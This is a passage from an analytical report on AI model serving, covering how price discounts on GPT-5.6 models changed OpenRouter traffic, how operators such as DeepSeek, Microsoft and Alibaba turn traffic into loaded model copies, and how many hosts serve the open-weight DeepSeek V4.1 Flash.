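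| Estimate | What customers could switch between | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2025 | Hosts of one open model | 1.11 |
| Lisk, 2025–26 | Groups of models from different developers | 0.78 (1.10 or 1.21 under other assumptions) |
| Luna discount, 2026 | Luna, other models, other sellers of Luna | 1.09 |
| Terra discount, 2026 | Terra, other models, other sellers of Terra | 1.77 |

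The elasticities from the discounts look too high compared with the others. Changing to another model takes more effort than changing to another host of the same model, so the elasticity for a model should be below 1.11, but Terra's is far above it. This may be partly because customers notice a widely advertised 60 or 90 per cent cut but overlook a host's small daily price changes, and partly because customers were changing sellers, as in the data of Demirer and colleagues.

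### Customers who changed seller

While OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half of list price, other sellers charged full price. Vercel passed on OpenAI's July cuts without adding a discount of its own, and Amazon's cloud service did the same, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). A developer already using Luna directly from OpenAI could halve the bill by sending the same requests through OpenRouter. The switch would count as growth in OpenRouter's data, but OpenAI's models would produce no more tokens worldwide and would need no extra copies.

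Two later events suggest that this was not the main cause. On 15 August the offer ended and OpenRouter's prices for Terra and Luna returned to what everyone else charged. Customers who had moved there for the discount no longer had a reason to stay, but traffic did not fall. On 17 August Sol got its own half-price offer, and OpenRouter reports that Sol's tokens jumped at once, as Terra's and Luna's had. This time customers of the rival gateway had no reason to move, because it announced the same discount on the same day (Zheng, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month*). Customers buying directly from OpenAI could still have moved, so some of Sol's jump may come from them.

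Sol's jump also makes it unlikely that Terra and Luna grew for an unrelated reason, such as favourable reviews or an app making them its default, because such a coincidence would have had to happen twice, on the days two separate discounts began. But OpenRouter's data on Sol's discount stop after four days, and the post gives no multiple for it. The next day, OpenAI also lowered Sol's list price to $4 and $20, at least until 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

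### After the discount

When the offer ended, the prices of Terra and Luna doubled, but over the next six days the two models together handled 38 per cent more tokens a day than they had averaged during the offer. If the elasticities above described a stable relation between price and use, Luna's traffic would have fallen by about 53 per cent and Terra's by about 71 per cent.

In a post on X on 28 August, OpenRouter attributed the higher volume mainly to "a few whales", meaning very large accounts. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the offer, about 32 per cent used them at all in the six days after it, and 18 per cent used them at or above their earlier pace. The share who kept using them may be higher than 32 per cent, because a customer who runs a job every other week could easily have run none in those six days.

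But the method may also push measured retention up. OpenRouter excluded banned, deleted and "churned" accounts from its data without defining "churned". In business, the word usually refers to customers who have stopped buying, and excluding them would make retention look better than it was.

Part of the 1.38 may come from averaging. If traffic climbed throughout the offer, it was well above the 19-day average in the last days, and could have dropped the following week and still exceeded that average. New customers may also have arrived as the models became better known. Some large customers may have built and tested software while the tokens were cheap, then fully deployed it just as the price went up. OpenRouter's figures can't separate these explanations, but each makes the elasticity hard to estimate, because use seems to depend on past prices and the passage of time as well as the current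 price.

When the offer ended, neither model went back to its launch price. Luna was still 80 per cent cheaper than on 9 July, and Terra was 20 per cent cheaper. The data therefore don't show what happens when a developer fully reverses a price cut.

### How far the growth was due to price

The baseline covers the first 18 days after launch, when people were still discovering all three models. In Fradkin's 2025 data, use of new models jumped at once and settled within a few weeks. If these models followed that pattern, their use settled just before the offer or during its first days. Comparing them with Sol corrects for this only if use of Sol was following the same path. It may not have been, because firms use small models for high-volume work such as sorting documents, and tend to test a model on that work before moving the work over.

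Sol is also an imperfect control because the discounts could affect its traffic. Some customers who would have chosen Sol presumably took Terra at a fifth of the price, which would slow Sol's growth. The discounts could also have increased Sol's traffic, because OpenAI recommends having Sol plan a coding job and Luna carry it out. If Sol would have grown by 50 per cent without the offer, instead of 11, the elasticities would be about 0.96 for Luna and 1.44 for Terra. Luna's would no longer be above one, but the lower price would still have increased its traffic ninefold.

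Other companies were competing for customers at the same time. Vercel's weekly digest *August 7, 2026* (2026) lists a half-price offer on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the release of Grok 4.6 and new weights for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These probably drew customers away from Terra and Luna and made the discounts look less effective.

OpenRouter has an interest in showing that discounts attract traffic, since it earns a percentage of what customers spend and its post could encourage developers to offer discounts. It did publish evidence that complicates this account, including the low share of customers who stayed. Outsiders can't check the figures against the underlying logs.

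Growth in tokens also overstates growth in computing. OpenRouter lists Terra at $2 per million input tokens, but customers pay an average of 54 to 78 cents at the two hosts that handle most of its traffic, because about 80 per cent of the input is cached. Cached input is text that the host has recently processed and kept, such as the long instructions an agent sends again with every step. Reading it takes much less work than processing it for the first time. If the discounts attracted agents that reread long documents hundreds of times, Luna's tokens could have grown 13.8 times while the computing needed to serve them grew much less.

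These doubts don't come close to explaining a twelvefold rise in traffic that began when the price fell and took less than three weeks. A price cut alone, with the weights unchanged, can multiply a model's traffic, at least on a gateway where customers can switch easily. The size of the effect across OpenAI is much less certain because OpenRouter handles only a small part of its business.

Traffic grew most for Luna, the least capable of the three models, and least for Sol, the most capable, so the covariance between ability and growth in the Price equation was negative. If OpenAI loaded copies in proportion to this traffic, the average ability of the GPT-5.6 copies in service fell during the offer, although each model was as good as it had been in July.

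## From requests to loaded copies: serving systems at DeepSeek, Microsoft and Alibaba

The number of copies operators load isn't strictly proportional to traffic, because they can only load whole copies, loading takes minutes or longer, and most operators keep some in reserve for busy periods and breakdowns. Engineers at DeepSeek, Microsoft and Alibaba have published enough about their serving systems to show when the number of loaded copies follows use.

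### What one copy can handle

A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt, mostly in parallel, and produce the first token of the answer. During decoding, they produce the remaining tokens one at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. To avoid reprocessing that text for every new token, the software keeps intermediate results in the chips' memory, in a store called the KV cache.

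The cache takes up a lot of room. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, lists its size for several models. Qwen-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights, needs 2,560 kilobytes for every token in a conversation, so a conversation of 4,000 tokens occupies about 10 gigabytes. The weights take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each, so four chips with 80 gigabytes each have room for the weights and about 17 such conversations at once. Cache size depends heavily on the model's design. InternLM2.5-7B needs only a quarter as much memory per token as Qwen-7B, which has about the same number of weights.

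One copy can work on all of those conversations together. Once a chip has fetched a block of weights from memory, it can apply them to many conversations in little more time than it needs for one. This is called batching, and it greatly increases output. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a report by engineers who work on the open-source serving software SGLang, gives figures for machines with Nvidia's H20 chips. A machine working on a single answer produced 271 tokens per second, while each machine in a system set up for maximum total output produced 4,670, about 17 times as many.

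Batching makes each user's answer slower, so operators set latency targets, which limit how long users should wait. Alibaba's standard for its online service is ten seconds for the first token and a tenth of a second for each one after that. A tighter target requires smaller batches, so each copy handles fewer tokens and the same traffic needs more copies. Two companies serving the same model to equally large audiences could therefore load very different numbers of copies if one promises faster answers.

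### From peak traffic to a number of copies

If an operator knows how many tokens per second one copy can handle within the latency targets, the number of copies follows from a short formula:

copies = max( minimum, ⌈ peak token rate / (tokens per second per copy × target utilisation) ⌉ )

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole copy. Target utilisation is the fraction of a copy's capacity that the operator plans to use, keeping the rest free for bursts of demand. The minimum is the number of copies the operator keeps loaded even when nobody is using the model, usually so that the service keeps running if a machine fails.

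The formula simplifies a constraint that *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses to plan capacity for traffic at Microsoft. In the paper's version, the number of copies multiplied by the token rate each can handle must at least equal the highest token rate forecast for the next hour.

In one of their examples, a copy handles 4,000 tokens per second. Suppose the operator keeps at least two copies and aims for 70 per cent utilisation, so that each copy counts for 2,800 tokens per second. If the model handles 4.32 billion tokens a day, the average is 50,000 per second, but the operator has to plan for the peak. If the peak is 90,000 per second, the operator needs 90,000 / 2,800 = 32.1, which rounds up to 33 copies.

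| Situation | Peak tokens per second | Tokens per second per copy | Copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 90,000 | 4,000 | 33 |
| Traffic doubles | 180,000 | 4,000 | 65 |
| Same daily total, spread more evenly | 60,000 | 4,000 | 22 |
| Traffic up 40 per cent, software 50 per cent faster | 126,000 | 6,000 | 30 |
| Rarely used model | 500 | 4,000 | 2 |
| The same model after tenfold growth | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

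For a popular model on unchanged software, the number of copies closely follows peak traffic. Traffic to the rarely used model can grow tenfold or fall to zero without changing its number of copies. Spreading the same daily tokens more evenly over the day cuts the number of copies by a third, so a price cut that mainly attracts overnight work could raise a model's token count substantially without adding copies.

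### When the autoscaler acts

Traffic changes by the minute, so operators leave the calculation to autoscaling software. The most obvious measurement for it to act on is the token rate. Jaiswal and colleagues describe traffic climbing to the 4,000 tokens per second that a copy can handle. If the autoscaler starts loading a new copy only when traffic reaches that limit, at minute 15, the copy is ready at minute 20, and for five minutes users wait longer than the operator promised. If it acts at 3,500 tokens per second, a small burst at minute 25 makes it load an unneeded copy. The ideal autoscaler would have started loading at minute 10, which requires a forecast.

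Five minutes is also optimistic for a large model. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that putting a different model on a machine takes about ten minutes if the weight file is stored in the same region and about two hours if it is in another. The chips do no useful work in the meantime. To protect users from delays, cloud companies typically keep more capacity than they need, according to the study.

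Many autoscalers measure memory use instead, tracking how much of the memory left over after loading the weights is taken up by conversations. The baseline autoscaler in the Microsoft study adds a copy when this share passes 70 per cent and removes one when it falls below 30. The wide gap keeps the software from repeatedly loading and unloading the same copy. If memory use rises in proportion to traffic, the gap also allows traffic to more than double without any change in the number of copies. That number therefore depends partly on past traffic, and a model whose use has been falling can have more copies than one whose use has been rising, even if their traffic is now identical.

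Each of these measurements can mislead. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared two periods of traffic on a fixed number of copies. Processing prompts made up most of the work in one period, and writing answers made up more of it in the other. The queues were about the same length, 40.6 and 42.4 requests including those in progress, and conversations took up less than 0.3 per cent of the cache memory in both. The copies processed more tokens in total during the prompt-heavy period, about 3,850 per second against 2,370, but missed their latency target only in that period. An autoscaler that used token rate to measure health would have ranked the two periods the wrong way round.

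### DeepSeek: 776 billion tokens a day on 227 machines

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the V3 and R1 models, published unusually complete figures in early 2025. Its *Day 6* post on GitHub covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time, and includes all use of the two models through the website, app and API. Users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were cached, and received 168 billion output tokens. The service ran on an average of 226.75 machines and a peak of 278, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips.

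Dividing all 776 billion tokens by the average number of machines gives about 3.4 billion tokens per machine per day, or 1.9 billion without the cached input. An estimate of the number of machines based on a public token count could therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two if the share of cached input is unknown.

DeepSeek ran prefill and decoding on separate machines. Each prefill machine processed about 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and each decoding machine produced about 14,800 output tokens per second. Over the day, the service averaged 7.04 million input tokens and 1.94 million output tokens per second, which would require 95.5 machines for prefill and 131.4 for decoding. The total of 226.9 is almost exactly the average DeepSeek reported, so the published figures are at least consistent with one another.

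Finding the number of copies takes another step, because each copy of these models runs across several machines. V3 and R1 divide part of each layer's weights into 256 blocks called experts and activate only eight of them for each token. In a prefill unit, DeepSeek spreads the experts over four machines (32 chips), with nine experts per layer on each chip. In a decoding unit, it spreads them over 18 machines (144 chips), with two experts per layer on each chip. Each unit therefore holds 288 experts per layer, a complete set plus 32 duplicates that help balance the load.

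If the whole service ran in units of these sizes, it had on average about 24 prefill units and seven decoding units, or roughly 31 complete sets of weights in memory for V3 and R1 together. Since answering a request takes both kinds of unit and there are fewer decoding units, the count could also be put at seven copies. Either way, at most a few dozen copies handled 776 billion tokens in a day.

DeepSeek also took some of the machines out of service every night, when traffic was low, and used them for research and training. The average number in service was 18 per cent below the peak. Measuring fitness by comparing the number of copies at noon with the number the following midnight would therefore make both models appear to be in decline, even in a week when their traffic was growing. The measurement has to start and end at the same time of day, and preferably on the same day of the week.

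These are DeepSeek's own figures for a single day, about five weeks after R1 came out, and they combine two weight files, V3 and R1. They show how much traffic a large, well-run service could handle per machine, but not how its copies were split between the two.

### The same weights, more tokens per copy

Other engineers soon tried to reach DeepSeek's throughput with software that anyone can use. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 12 machines with H100 chips. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a test of R1 on the H20, which has much less computing power than the H100.

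| Measurement | Chips | Input tokens per second per machine | Output tokens per second per machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, live service, February 2025 | H800 | 73,700 (about 32,000 uncached) | 14,800 |
| LMSYS, test, May 2025 | H100 | 52,300 | 22,300 |
| LMSYS, test, September 2025 | H20 | 16,500 | 5,700 |

The comparison is rough because the May test used prompts of 2,000 tokens and the September test used prompts of 4,096. DeepSeek's live service also held an average of 4,989 tokens of conversation in memory while generating each output token, and longer conversations slow decoding. Even so, a host would need about 2.6 times as many H20 machines to decode the traffic that DeepSeek handled with H800 machines.

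Software improvements also raise throughput on chips that a host already owns. vLLM, another open-source serving program, reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200 chip on DeepSeek models after a series of such improvements, or 17,600 for eight chips, according to its developers. The most extreme case is DeepSeek V4 on AMD's chips, whose speed the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked after the model's release. The software barely worked in the first days, and by day 26 AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times as fast. A host is unlikely to have moved much traffic onto AMD chips before the improvement, so this probably didn't lead anyone to unload 99 copies out of every 100. But it shows that the weights alone are a poor guide to how many copies a given amount of traffic needs.

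Gains of this kind can reduce the number of copies a model needs even while its traffic is growing. If OpenAI's 20 per cent saving on serving GPT-5.6 came entirely from more tokens per copy, each copy could handle 25 per cent more tokens. If the saving applied to Sol, and Sol's traffic grew everywhere by the 11 per cent it gained on OpenRouter, OpenAI could have served Sol with about 11 per cent fewer copies (1.11 / 1.25 = 0.89). Luna's much larger growth would still have required many more copies.

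### Microsoft: loading copies before the traffic arrives

Jaiswal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, studied requests to large language models in three American regions during a week in November 2024. Interactive requests, from products such as chatbots and coding tools, rose and fell with the working day. Batch jobs, such as summarising a company's documents, arrived more steadily and could wait for hours.

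If the operator keeps separate copies for interactive and batch work, many of the interactive copies are idle at night. The researchers simulated a single pool, in which batch jobs wait in a queue and go to interactive copies when those are less than 60 per cent full. Over one day, the single pool used 52 fewer copy-hours than separate pools to handle the same requests, where a copy-hour is one copy loaded for one hour.

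The full system, SageServe, adds forecasting. Once an hour, it uses a standard statistical method to predict the token rate for each model in each region from past rates. The planner takes the highest rate predicted for the hour and adds a buffer of 10 per cent of the batch work that arrived in the previous hour. An optimisation program then chooses how many copies to add or remove at the lowest cost, counting both the price of extra machines and the time they spend loading weights. Each region must be able to serve a set fraction of its own peak, and the regions together must be able to serve all the demand.

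One version of SageServe uses the forecast only to set the target number of copies, and adds copies when memory use passes 70 per cent. Loading every extra copy at the start of the hour would waste chips, because the peak might be 50 minutes away. Another version allows for bad forecasts in the last 20 minutes of the hour. It keeps adding copies beyond the target if traffic is at least five times the prediction, and keeps removing them if traffic is half the prediction or less.

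In simulation, SageServe reduced chip time by up to 25 per cent and the waste from loading models by up to 80 per cent while meeting every latency target. The simulation used real requests, more than 8 million according to the paper's abstract and more than 10 million according to its introduction. The simulator predicted how long the chips would take to within 3 per cent of measurements on real machines. The simulation covered four open-weight models, Bloom and three versions of Llama, so the exact savings may not carry over to the much larger models behind Microsoft's main products.

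In the one-day comparison of separate and shared pools, the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, got so few requests that they stayed at the minimum number of copies throughout.

SageServe also weakens the link between traffic and copies. When Microsoft's own products need fewer copies of a model, the system keeps the spare ones loaded and rents them to outside customers at a lower price, and it can take them back in about a minute. During some periods, a quarter of the copies in a region were available to rent this way. If outside customers use them only because they are cheap, the copies attract the traffic, whereas in the evolutionary story traffic leads to more copies.

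### Alibaba: thousands of chips for rarely used models

Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio sells access to many models, most of which get little use. Xiang and colleagues analysed 167.6 million requests to 779 of them. The 730 or so least-used models (94.1 per cent) got only 1.35 per cent of the requests but took up 17.7 per cent of the 30,000 chips, or around 5,300. That is about 16 times as many chips per request as the popular models used.

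The main reason is that each model has a minimum number of copies. Customers expect an answer within seconds even from a model that hardly anyone uses, so Alibaba kept every model loaded on dedicated chips.

The obvious remedy is to let several models share a chip, but few models fit in its memory together. An 80-gigabyte chip holds at most two models with 14 billion weights each. Loading each model only when a request arrives helps less than one might expect, because answers take a long time to write. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and each takes T seconds, the chance that a model has at least one request in progress is

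1 − e^(−λT)

Alibaba's rarely used models each received an average of 0.037 requests per second (λ), or one every 27 seconds, and a request took 16.79 seconds to serve (T), so each model was busy about 46 per cent of the time. A hundred such models together receive fewer than four requests per second, but about 46 are busy at any moment. If a model has to finish its answers before another can use its chip, the operator needs about 46 chips, or roughly one for every two models.

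Aegaeon switches models in the middle of an answer. This works because chips produce tokens faster than users need them. Suppose three models share a chip, each needs 0.025 seconds to produce a token, and the target is one token every 0.1 seconds. In a three-second turn, a model produces 120 tokens for each of its conversations, enough to keep users supplied for 12 seconds. The three turns take nine seconds and switching between models takes another three, so each model gets its next turn just as its users run out of text.

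Switching has to be quick for this to work. Ordinary serving software can take as long as 26.9 seconds to start up a model with 13 billion weights, much of it spent on work unrelated to the weights. Aegaeon does this work once and reuses the results for every model, keeps weight files in the machine's ordinary memory, and often starts copying the next model onto the chip while the current one is still running. Together, these steps bring switching time below a second. In tests on 16 chips, ten of which did the decoding, Aegaeon served up to 70 models while meeting at least 90 per cent of its token deadlines. However, when Xiang and colleagues cut the latency targets to a fifth of their normal values, Aegaeon did no better than an older system that keeps two models on each chip.

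Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 models in the live marketplace, which reduced the number of chips from 1,192 to 213. Alibaba Cloud (2025) has since said that Model Studio uses the system's core technologies. Of the 47 models, 28 run on a single chip and 19 need four, so one copy of each would occupy 104 chips. If copies were the same size before the change, Alibaba had kept about eleven copies of the average model, even though the average model got one request every 27 seconds. Xiang and colleagues say the company keeps extra capacity for peaks and failures, which suggests its effective minimum was far above one or two copies.

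The number of chips serving the 47 models could fall by 82 per cent without any change in demand. The change probably made the models less likely to be withdrawn, because an unpopular model that needs a chip for a few seconds at a time costs its operator much less than one that holds several chips all day. But if their loaded copies fell by the same proportion as the chips, their fitness over the change was about 0.18, and an outsider tracking those copies would have concluded that the models were dying out. Keeping the weights in ordinary memory also makes the line between a loaded copy and a stored file less clear, since a model can switch between the two several times in a minute.

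### Moving copies between models in seconds

Zhang and colleagues consider a cluster with no free chips, where adding a copy of one model means taking chips from another. Each model in their system has sleeping copies, which have finished starting up but no longer have their weights in the chips' memory. The software wakes a copy by loading its weights back into that memory, which takes seconds.

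The system then has to decide which model should give up a copy and which should get it. As the earlier comparison of prompt-heavy and answer-heavy traffic shows, queues, memory use and token rates are poor guides. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how much service each waiting or active request is getting:

S = (a · prefill rate + decode rate) / (active requests + b · waiting requests)

Both rates are in tokens per second. The weight a is usually below one, because processing a prompt token affects a user's waiting time less than producing an output token. The weight b is usually above one, because requests in the queue are using up their allowed waiting time. The system divides S by the lowest S at which the model still reliably meets its latency target. A result of 0.5 means the model's requests are getting half the service they need.

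With a set to 0.1 as an illustration, and the few waiting requests counted like the rest, the prompt-heavy traffic gets (0.1 × 2,852 + 1,003) / 40.6 = 31.7, and the answer-heavy traffic gets (0.1 × 832 + 1,540) / 42.4 = 38.3. The traffic that missed its target now has the lower score, as it should. (The order reverses if a is above about 0.23, so the weight has to be set carefully for each model.)

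Zhang and colleagues tested the system on seven recorded or synthetic traffic patterns, against an autoscaler that monitors cache memory and can wake sleeping copies just as quickly. The system's 95th-percentile response time was between 11.9 and 79 per cent lower. Both systems had the same fixed supply of chips, so the improvement came from allocating them better among the models.

In a pool like this, the number of copies of a model depends on the needs of the other models as well as on its own traffic. If all the models are the same size, the total number of copies can't grow, so the average fitness in the replicator equation is one, and each copy one model gains is lost by another. A model can lose copies even as its own traffic rises if another model's requests are waiting longer relative to their target. The operator sets those targets, so chips can move from a model with a loose latency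 target to one with a strict target, even if users like both equally.

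## DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: one weight file run by many hosts

Alibaba decides how many copies of a rarely used model to keep on its own chips. For a closed model, only the developer and perhaps a few cloud partners make such decisions. With an open-weight model, any company that has the chips can load the file and sell access to it, so when demand grows, existing hosts can load more copies and new companies can become hosts.

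The earlier formula for one operator then becomes a sum over all hosts:

N = Σₕ max( mₕ, ⌈ Tₕ / (cₕ · uₕ) ⌉ )

Here N is the total number of loaded copies, Tₕ is the peak token rate at host h, cₕ is the token rate one copy can handle there, uₕ is the target utilisation and mₕ is the minimum number of copies the host keeps loaded. Customers influence only Tₕ, and each host decides whether to serve the model.

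### Twenty-nine hosts

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026 as the cheaper tier of its V4.1 family. According to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2026), the model has 552 billion weights but uses 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Its cache takes about a quarter of the memory that the previous Flash generation's did, so one copy can hold more conversations at once.

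The file is fairly easy to host because it fits on one machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, DeepSeek stores the expert weights in a four-bit format and the rest in eight bits, which makes the file roughly 300 gigabytes. Because the weights are already compressed, hosts have less reason to compress them further and so serve copies that differ from the original.

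On 23 November OpenRouter listed 29 hosts for the September version. For some, such as Together, Fireworks and DeepInfra, the main business is running other companies' models. Others, including Google, Alibaba, Baidu and Cohere, develop models that compete with DeepSeek's. A rival that hosts DeepSeek's model earns money from customers who would otherwise have bought access to it elsewhere.

By 1 December, a newer edition of OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* listed 25 hosts, including River, which was not among the 29 listed a week earlier. At least five of those 29 must therefore have left, unless one had only changed its name.

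The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports more than 40 hosts for the model's October update. That may be right, since a newer and more popular version should attract more hosts, but no other source confirms it. The figure could also be a count of offers rather than hosts. Several companies sell the same model at two or three prices, for instance charging more for faster service, and the 29 hosts of the September version had 37 offers.

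Even the count of companies is only a rough guide to how many hold copies of the weights, because a listed company could sell access but pass its requests to another host's machines.

### What the hosts charge

Ten of the 37 offers were priced at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, the same as DeepSeek's own peak price. LLM Gateway's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* gives the company's peak hours, which correspond to 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 on weekdays in Beijing. On release day, LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter* (2026) listed half the peak price, presumably the rate for all other hours. Lower prices at night and on weekends encourage customers to move work away from the peak, which reduces the number of copies needed.

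Of the other offers, 25 had a lower input price and two had a higher one. A developer that releases its model's weights has little power to keep prices up, because hosts can undercut it without having paid to train the model.

Listed input prices ranged from $0.006 to $0.45, but most customers paid far less than the list price because hosts charge very little for cached text. If a host charges p for new input and c for cached input, and a fraction h of the input is cached, the average price is

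e = (1 − h) · p + h · c

One host charged 13 cents per million tokens for new input and 0.2 cents for cached input. Its customers paid an average of 0.686 cents per million input tokens, which means that 96.2 per cent of their input was cached. The same calculation for all the offers on 1 December, weighted by each offer's share of tokens, gives about 90 per cent. On DeepSeek's own service in February 2025, 56 per cent of input was cached. Most of the tokens in V4.1 Flash's weekly totals are therefore probably cached input.

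The cached share of input tokens also differs greatly between hosts. It was 96.2 per cent at one host and 31 per cent at the host with the lowest share, so the second host's chips had to process about 18 times as much new text per million input tokens. The same weights on the same hardware would serve very different amounts of traffic at these two companies.

### How splitting the traffic changes the number of copies

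On 1 December the four largest offers handled 42 per cent of the September version's tokens on OpenRouter, and the 13 smallest together handled 3.3 per cent. The largest, with 13.2 per cent, was almost certainly DeepInfra's, which had the lowest output price of any ordinary offer. But the third largest charged the full $1.20 for output, so some customers chose it for a reason other than price, perhaps speed.

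Small hosts make the total number of copies less responsive to demand. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each copy handles 2,800 tokens per second and every host keeps at least two copies. The table compares two cases. In the first, one company serves all the traffic. In the second, ten hosts split 90 per cent of it equally and 15 small hosts split the rest.

| Peak tokens per second | Copies with one host | Copies with 25 hosts |
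| --- | --- | --- |
| 90,000 | 33 | 60 |
| 180,000 | 65 | 90 |
| 360,000 | 129 | 150 |

When traffic grows fourfold, the single host loads 3.9 times as many copies, but the 25 hosts together load only 2.5 times as many. The 15 small hosts stay at their minimum of two copies throughout. An unpopular open model can therefore have many more copies than its traffic needs.

This holds only while the list of hosts stays the same. A small host that stops serving the model removes all its copies at once. A new host adds at least its minimum number of copies before it has any customers, because it has to load the model before it can sell access.

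Having many hosts also protects a model's traffic from failures, because when one host of an open model breaks down, its traffic goes to another host's copies of the same file. OpenRouter calculated that its customers got an answer 99.85 per cent of the time over one day in November, and that the figure would have been 98.29 per cent if it had not sent failed requests to another host. Traffic also moves to other copies of the same file when customers switch hosts to save money, as in Demirer and colleagues' estimates of how use responds to price.

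The copies may not all perform equally well. OpenRouter runs its own tests on several offers of V4.1 Flash. They scored between 89.1 and 91.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and between 71.4 and 76.7 on TAU-bench, which tests the use of software tools. Part of this spread must be chance, and the rest probably comes from serving software and settings, since the hosts all start from the same file.

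### The October update replaces the September file

On 17 October DeepSeek published a revised version, V4.1 Flash 1017, as a separate weight file. vLLM calls it a minor update and makes it the default in its guide. Customers get much the same product, but for counting copies it is a new replicator that competes with the September file for chips. OpenRouter ranks the two separately. The table gives tokens per week in trillions.

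| Week in 2026 | All models on OpenRouter | September file | October update | Both as a share of all tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 41 | not yet released | 24% |
| 19–25 October | 188 | below 33.6 | 33.6 | 18–36% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 15.4 | 65 | 38% |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 13.5 | 100 | 45% |

The first week's figures come from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which reports that the September file's traffic had grown 60 per cent in a week and was more than three times that of the next model. Two weeks later the update already ranked first, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The November figures are from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and, for the last week, from the Hong Kong news service etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026).

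DeepSeek switched some customers to the new file by redirecting the model name "deepseek-flash" in its API, so software that used this name changed weights without anyone editing it. OpenRouter also offers a name that always leads to the newest Flash model. LLM Gateway lists DeepSeek's own service for the September file as deactivated since 24 October, a week after the update appeared.

If the model had been closed, the September file would have gone out of use at that point. DeepSeek could stop running the file itself, but it could not make 25 other companies stop. In the last week of November, the file was still the third most used model on OpenRouter, with about twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 5.5. Its traffic had fallen by two thirds since early October, at a pace that depended on the separate decisions of many hosts and customers.

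The update's growth is harder to explain. Its tokens rose by 35 trillion in the last week of November, more than four fifths of all the growth on OpenRouter that week. The update cost the same as its predecessor, according to the South Korean newspaper The Dong-A Ilbo, so a price cut does not explain the jump. A few very large accounts could have caused most of it, as OpenRouter believes happened with GPT-5.6 after the summer discounts. A few apps matter a great deal for the September file. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program, sent it 10.3 trillion tokens. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which users can connect to other companies' models, came second with 4.83 trillion. If the developers of one such program change its default model, several trillion tokens can move within days.

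### Tokens, requests and spending

DeepSeek's success was part of a wider rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter. The apparent size of that rise depends heavily on what one counts.

For the week of 5 to 11 October, Global Times gives Chinese models 86.74 trillion tokens and American ones 18.97 trillion, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. These totals cover only the nine models named in OpenRouter's chart, as Yicai Global makes clear for a later week. The other 66.3 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine. Depending on how those tokens were split between the two countries' models, the full ratio could be anywhere from almost even (86.7 to 85.3 trillion) to about 8 to 1, and the published total isn't enough to narrow that range.

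Totals for the top nine can jump when a model just misses the list. etnet reports that usage of American models fell 27 per cent in the last week of November, to 13.94 trillion tokens, and that Chinese models had 11.9 times as many. That American total is exactly the sum of the tokens for two models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, whereas the top nine had included three American models the week before. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was now tenth with 4.33 trillion tokens, just behind a Chinese model with 4.37 trillion. Including it raises the American total to 18.27 trillion, about 5 per cent less than the week before, and lowers the ratio to 9 to 1. DonanımHaber, which used a list of ten, also gives a ratio of nine.

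The October gap was much smaller when measured by requests. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that Chinese developers had about 48 per cent of requests in the week of 5 to 11 October, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3 per cent. The comparison covers every model, not only the top nine, but leaves out smaller American developers such as Nvidia. DeepSeek had 24.5 per cent, OpenAI 18.6 and Google 17.8.

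A one-line question and a long programming job each count as one request. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, customers of the rival gateway Vercel used it for agent work, and each request took about twelve times as many tokens as a request to the earlier K2.5, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). A developer can therefore gain a large share of tokens with few additional requests.

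Older files also look much more heavily used when use is counted in requests rather than tokens. OpenRouter publishes separate counts by length of request. In the week beginning 2 November, the October update had 252 million requests in the 10,000-token band, the September file had 213 million, and the April and July versions of the older V4 Flash had 210 and 199 million. By tokens, neither V4 Flash version was among the ten most-used models. Long agent jobs had apparently moved to the newest file, while short, routine requests stayed on the old ones. Hosts have to keep copies of all four files loaded to answer these requests.

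Measuring by spending changes the result again. Codesota's *One year of weekly token data* (2026) estimates each developer's revenue on OpenRouter by multiplying tokens by prices. In the four weeks to mid-April, the six Chinese developers it lists had 52 per cent of tokens and 22 per cent of spending, while Anthropic had 12 per cent of tokens and 46 per cent of spending. DeepSeek, which had not yet released V4 Flash or V4.1 Flash, had 6.3 per cent of tokens and 0.9 per cent of spending.

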